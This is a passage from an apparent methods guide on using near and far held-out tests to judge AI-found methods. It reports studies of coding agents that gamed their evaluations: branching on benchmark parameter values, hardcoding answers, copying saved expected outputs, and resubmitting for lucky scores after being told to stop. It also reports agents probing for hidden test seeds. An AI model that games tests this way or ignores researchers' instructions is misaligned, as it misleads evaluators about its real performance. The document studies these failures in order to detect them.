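6. Run the search and draw up a short list of three to five methods, including a simple one from lower on the leaderboard.
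7. Drop any method whose score falls sharply on the near selection set, then choose one by its average on the far selection families. If two are about equal, take the simpler.
8. Run the chosen method once on the near and far final tests, and report every family's score.

If the method fails the final test and the team changes the search in response, the final-test families become part of the development set, even if no agent has seen an item from them. The next version then needs new families for its final test, so a team with more than ten families has good reason to keep one or two in reserve.

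With five families or fewer, the team should usually do without a far selection set, choose among finalists on near samples, and put two families in the final test. If the claim covers only known attacks, the team can use all the families in the search, and near sets are enough. Rotation makes sense when searches take little compute, or when the team wants to know whether it can trust its search process on many future problems. When a wrong approval could cause serious harm, the team should put more of the families in the final test, even if the resulting method is somewhat worse.

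## Reading the difference between near and far scores

After the final test, a team has a near score and several far scores, and the far ones are usually lower. It is tempting to conclude that the search overfitted, but a drop has at least five possible explanations:

- Gaming: the method recognises the development material and treats it specially.
- Overfitting: the method recognises nothing, but it relies on a regularity that only the development material has.
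- No room to improve: the untrained model already does so well on the far set that no method could add much.
- A missing capability: the method needs an ability that the model lacks on the new material, as when one of the weak-to-strong methods moved to coding.
- A different mechanism: the far set tests a failure with another cause, which the method doesn't address.

Different causes of a gap between near and far scores are hard to tell apart in a trained model because nobody can read the cause from the weights. When a search produces ordinary programs, an auditor can look for the cause in the code.

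### Sixteen failures with readable causes

Gallego did this for the GPU programs that lost their gains on a held-out configuration. The study isn't safety work, but it includes a set of failed far tests whose causes others can check.

Ten of the 22 tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each search, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 received a slow but working program and had 10 to 15 rounds to speed it up. Each round tested the new version on a few configurations (settings such as problem size or the kind of arithmetic) and kept it if it beat the best version so far. The best version then ran once on a held-out configuration that had given the search no feedback. Nobody asked the models to game the test, and the cryptography instructions required programs to read every parameter at run time.

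Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the development configurations. Sixteen of those 53 programs (30%) failed to keep a 5% gain on the held-out configuration. The table shows the causes, with one example of each. Speeds are multiples of the original program's speed.

| Cause | Programs | Example | Development speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
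| Special treatment of the measured configurations | 9 | A fast route for one parameter value | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers elsewhere | 2 | A wrong constant in code that never ran during the search | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Overfitting to the statistics of the measured configurations | 3 | A way of sharing out work that assumes evenly spread data | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve | 2 | A wave simulation already at 97% of the chip's limit | 1.26 | 1.00 |

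The first example is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies d tables of numbers together. The value of d was 2 in every development configuration and 3 in the held-out one, which also used a different number system. In the fourth round, Opus added a line that checked whether d was 2. If so, the program ran hand-written code with three multiplications for each pair of entries and no loop. Otherwise it ran general code, and speeding that up would not have improved the development score. In its note on the change, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case".

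Compared with the original, the program ran 8.14 times as fast in development and 10% slower on the held-out configuration. Its answers were still correct, so it would have passed a test of correctness alone.

GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 10.1 times as fast in development and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out configuration, so the held-out configuration did have room for improvement. A safety team can make the same check by running several finished methods on the far set. If one improves the score a lot, the set has room for improvement and the model can do what the set requires, at least with that method.

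Some gaming is much harder to spot. In another task, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. The development configurations used three copies of the routine at once, and the program ran at 2.10 times its original speed. The held-out configuration used fifteen copies, which overflowed the chip's fastest memory, and the program ran at only 0.34 times its original speed. The new code never checks which configuration it is running on. Gallego still counts this as special treatment, though "overfitting" would also be a reasonable label.

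A second language model regraded 21 programs without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15. On the simpler question of whether a program had gamed the test, the two agreed on 18. The exact split between causes is therefore uncertain. Each search also ran only once, though Gallego repeated three of Opus's. In the repeats, the table-multiplying program again lost its gain (5.3 in development, 0.89 held out), this time because Opus had sped up the arithmetic for one number system and neglected the other. The search with the lookup tables found no improvement the second time.

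A program can also pass despite a large drop in its score. The score of Opus's program for scattering data into buckets fell from 8.36 to 1.18 when the data became uneven, but the program still counts as one of the 37 successes because 1.18 is above the pass mark of 1.05.

*SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that exploit their tests, uses a simpler rule. It counts a program as reward hacking if it is faster than the original on the public test but no faster on the private one. The wave simulation would count as a hack under this rule, even though no program could have run much faster on its held-out configuration. Such a rule is useful for flagging programs to examine, but it doesn't show why they failed.

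### What the search may know about the held-out set

The instructions for three of the twelve cryptography tasks mistakenly named the held-out configuration. Four winning programs contained a separate branch written for that configuration, and all four passed the held-out test. Excluding them lowers the share of winning programs that passed from 70% to 62%.

Gallego then reran the three tasks with each model, once with the leaked information and once without it. Four of the nine programs written with the leak had a branch for the held-out configuration because the instructions had named it. All four branches disappeared when the leak was removed.

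The effect on speed is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. For one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the leak was removed, which Gallego takes as a sign that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, the other two models failed with the leak and passed without it. With one run per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

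Keeping a held-out value secret doesn't help if the agents can guess it. In one search without the leak, GPT-5.5 still wrote a branch for the held-out length, 32 bytes, which is standard for a cryptographic digest. It also tuned its branches for the other lengths, so this program carried over properly. Gallego concludes that held-out values must be undisclosed and hard to enumerate, so that nobody could list the likely ones in advance.

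The paper proves a version of this. Suppose a program can treat up to L named values specially, each changing its score by at most σ, and that no value has a probability above μ. If the search scores its programs on N randomly drawn configurations, special treatment can inflate the winner's expected score by at most

2σL√(μ/N)

With 128 named values, 2,048 configurations and about 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, the bound is 0.018σ. In simulation, an attack in the same setting inflates the score by about 0.14σ if there are only 128 possible values. The bound doesn't cover programs that exploit a range of values or a statistical pattern, such as the program that assumed evenly spread data.

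Random seeds can be easy to guess because people tend to choose small numbers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) studied agents that evolve programs and run their own experiments. In three of their analyses, the agents tried to reconstruct hidden test cases from the scores, including by scanning through seeds. None of these attempts succeeded, but a team that generates its held-out data should still use a long random seed.

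An agent that searches the web for work on jailbreaks will also find the few well-known public benchmarks that its evaluators are likely to hold out. Chen and colleagues did not mention the held-out benchmark in their agents' briefing, and a monitoring model rejected any training program that used benchmark data, including data from the held-out set. These precautions guard against copying, but an agent could still design a method with a well-known benchmark in mind, so an unpublished held-out set is safer.

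Gallego gives six rules for designing held-out tests:

1. Check the task instructions for anything that identifies the held-out material.
2. Treat any axis with a short public list of values as already compromised. For an axis such as size, choose an unusual value. Two of the held-out tests caught special treatment only because their sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two.
3. Don't rely on prohibitions. The instructions for the table-multiplying task forbade building parameter values into the program. Opus's program complied by reading d from memory and then branching on it.
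4. Scan the code for branches that test configuration values, but don't stop there. A scan would miss the lookup tables, and it would miss a constant that was wrong by 5 parts in 2³³.
5. Measure the optimised quantity itself on the held-out material. Of the nine programs that gave the measured configurations special treatment, eight gave correct answers on the held-out one but ran slower than the original.
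6. Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

The fourth rule can also work for trained models, because the program that trains them is readable even if the weights are not. Chen and colleagues had one monitor read each training program before it ran and another compare the program with the agent's written description.

### Announcing the test without revealing it

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, describe a search that went from heavy memorisation to none. Given an error-filled speech-recognition transcript of a person reciting from the Quran, the task was to identify the verses and divide the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

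In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings throughout, and the error report printed the correct verses for each mistake a program made. Claude averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, including one entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer, while Claude's contained none. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, when the Claude runs had stopped, and gained most of its final lead later.

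In the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings and told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not carry over. They also removed the correct verses from the error report and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs now contained no memorised verse numbers.

Because the researchers made four changes at once, nobody knows how much the announcement contributed. Removing the answers from the error report may have mattered more. But the result fits with Gallego's leak experiment. Agents can aim at a held-out set if they learn what is in it, but knowing only that it exists gives them a reason to improve general performance. A team can tell its agents that it will test the winning method on unseen kinds of material, without naming them.

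The second study also shows how a gap between scores can mislead. The held-out recordings came from the same source as the others, so they formed a near set.

| Run | Development score | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
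| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's scores worsened by 0.231 on average and Claude's by 0.052, but most of this apparent difference in overfitting comes from one mistake. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and Codex's second program failed to reject one of them, which worsened its score by 0.5. Without that error, Codex's average gap is 0.065 against Claude's 0.052, and Codex has the better held-out results.

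When choosing between methods, a team should compare their held-out scores, not the sizes of their drops. A method that falls from 0.90 on the development set to 0.60 on the held-out set is still better than one that falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The first method's extra work on the development recordings was mostly wasted, but it did no harm.

### Scores that look better than they are

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report from Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes a search in which several Claude agents tried to teach a model bundles of made-up associations. The held-out score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well.

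The team later went through the logs and asked copies of the agents what they had been doing at various points. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public score was uninformative and was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had noticed that the held-out score was noisy and submitted almost identical settings more than ten times in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

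The team judged that this cheating had not degraded the run as a whole. But a leaderboard showed the agents a held-out score for every submission, so the score that rose steadily was only a development score. Anyone can check for one warning sign, a long series of near-identical submissions.

Telling agents to stop may not work. In another of Arcadia's runs, a language model judged a piece of writing, and the agents resubmitted the same text until it got a high score. They kept resubmitting it after the researchers asked them to try something else.

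A result reported as transfer can also include further optimisation for the new task. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent spend seven days speeding up one type of attention, a central operation in language models. The resulting program was up to 3.5% faster than the chip maker's own. The agent then spent about 30 minutes adapting it to a second type of attention, where it was up to 7.0% faster. This is good evidence that the agent can reuse its work quickly, but the second figure is for the adapted program, so it doesn't show how an unchanged program would score on a far set.

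### Looking for failures instead of sampling them

A far set samples conditions that someone thought of beforehand. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, instead search for inputs on which a finished program does worse than the human-written one it replaced. They tested 30 programs that AI systems had evolved for five jobs, such as scheduling database transactions and placing models on graphics chips. The search has four main steps:

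1. Extract the adjustable parameters from the evaluation code and have an agent work out which combinations are valid.
2. Assign a separate agent to each kind of weakness: crashes, slow running, heavy memory use and poor solutions.
3. Run the old and new programs on the same inputs, and keep the inputs on which the new one is worse. Give priority to inputs that make it behave in new ways.
4. Group the failures by the part of the code responsible, so that variations on one fault count once.

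They found 49 distinct weaknesses. For example, one program decides how many copies of each part of a language model to make. The original assigned one copy at a time to the busiest part, while the evolved version assigned 20 at a time from a list of the busiest parts. Given a model with eight parts and 288 copies to assign, the evolved version tried to read past the end of its eight-item list and crashed. Testing on a far set of larger models would probably not have revealed this fault, because it appears when there are few parts.

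Random testing and three other standard approaches had six hours each, but none found any of the inputs on which the evolved programs gave worse solutions without crashing or slowing down. These failures often depended on an unusual combination of settings.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses. When they added a warning to the evolving model's instructions, all five new programs still had at least one weakness. When they ran the search for weaknesses on every candidate and penalised those that failed, the search found no weaknesses in the resulting programs. But the gain over the human program fell from about 20% to zero for model placement and from about 50% to 4% for transactions. For copy assignment, it rose from 12% to 21%.

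Much of the original improvement may therefore have depended on the weaknesses. But the clean results are also development results, because the evolving model had received feedback from the same search for weaknesses. A new search by someone else might find more weaknesses.

A safety team could adapt the approach by searching for prompts on which the trained model behaves worse than the untrained one. This would complement a far set without replacing it, because the search can find bad cases but can't measure how common they are, and comparing the two models can't reveal a fault they share.

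### From the scores to a claim

The table lists the usual starting points for interpreting a result. "Holds" means the gain over the untrained model is about as large as it was in development.

| Near result | Far result | Likely causes | Next check | Claim the team can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls about as far as near | Lucky selection, or fitting to particular items | Retrain with new seeds and score on fresh samples | The smaller near gain, on material like the development set |
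| Holds | Falls in every family | Gaming, overfitting, a missing capability or a different mechanism | Read the method, then train it on part of the far material and test on the rest | It works on material like the development set |
| Holds | Falls in some families | The search covered too few kinds of material | Compare the families that fail, and test the abilities they require | It works in the families where it passed, by name |
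| Holds | No gain, but the untrained model scores near the maximum | No room to improve | Find harder items from the same family | No claim of improvement in that family |
| Holds | Worse than the untrained model | Special treatment, or a side effect of training | Search for other inputs that get worse | Use only on the tested kind of material, with a warning |
| Holds | Holds | Real generalisation, a leak, a shared shortcut or a scoring flaw | Check what the agents knew, and use another scorer | It works in families like those tested, within the margin of error |
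| Falls | Holds | Noise, an easier far set or excessive refusal | Compare with the untrained model, and test harmless requests | No general claim until the checks are finished |

A particularly useful check is to train on part of the far set and test on the rest. If the score rises sharply, the method can work there and the development set was too narrow. If it barely changes, a missing capability or a different mechanism becomes a more likely explanation, and a simple test of the required ability can help distinguish the two.

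Kramár and colleagues investigated why their held-out results were worse than the results AlphaEvolve was optimising, and then ran a larger search. This is a sensible way to improve a method, but the same held-out data can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose the company with the email assistant has trained it to ignore instructions hidden in messages. The company tests the winning method on new samples of the attacks used in the search, and on three attack families not used in the search. Each row has 300 attacks, and all the numbers are invented. The last column gives the share of harmless messages that the assistant handles correctly, before and after training.

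| Test set | Attacks resisted, untrained | Attacks resisted, trained | Headroom closed | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Near | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Far: instructions in another language | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 → 0.81 |
| Far: instructions split between messages | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Far: instructions in calendar invitations | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

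The near result is good. Only 0.05 of the headroom closed in development is lost on the near set, so luck and fitting to particular attacks explain little of the score.

The trained assistant resists 71% of far attacks on average, compared with 58% for the untrained one, a gain of 13 percentage points. With only three families, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −25 to 51 points, so the company can't claim that the method helps against new kinds of attack in general.

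Calendar invitations have the highest score, 0.95, but the score was already 0.94 before training. The one-point gain closes 17% of the headroom, but that percentage is nearly meaningless because the headroom was only six points and the gain is well within sampling error. The company needs harder calendar attacks before it can learn anything about this family.

The last column shows that the assistant now mishandles 19% of harmless messages in the other-language family, up from 4%. Its results on attacks in that family otherwise look like a clear success, but it may have learned to distrust foreign languages instead of hidden instructions.

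The assistant does worst on split instructions, still obeying 63% of these attacks, and an attacker who discovers them will use them. To find out why it obeys, the company could first check whether the model can follow a harmless instruction split between two messages. If it can, the failures probably don't come from an inability to connect the parts, and the company could train the method on half of the split attacks and test it on the other half.

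For now, the company can say that the method greatly improves resistance to the kinds of attack used in the search, but it should publish the 0.37 next to that claim. An average alone would hide the result for the worst family, and without the untrained scores a reader would probably think the calendar result was the method's greatest success.

### Flaws that show at no distance

Comparing near and far scores can reveal a problem only if the problem affects them differently. If one scorer grades every set with the same flaw, a method that exploits the flaw will score well at every distance. The shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study passed the out-of-distribution tests for a similar reason.

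In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent's score rose when it used stock phrases that the judge scored highly, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. Testing the agent on another set of defects with the same judge would probably have produced the same false improvement. To detect this, the team had to compare the agent's findings with the actual defects.

The same paper describes agents that found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They could have done this however far the held-out set was from the development set, as long as they had access to the answers. The developers noticed because the agents passed a faulty test case that no agent could pass without cheating. A safety team can deliberately include a few impossible items in every set and investigate any method that gets them right.
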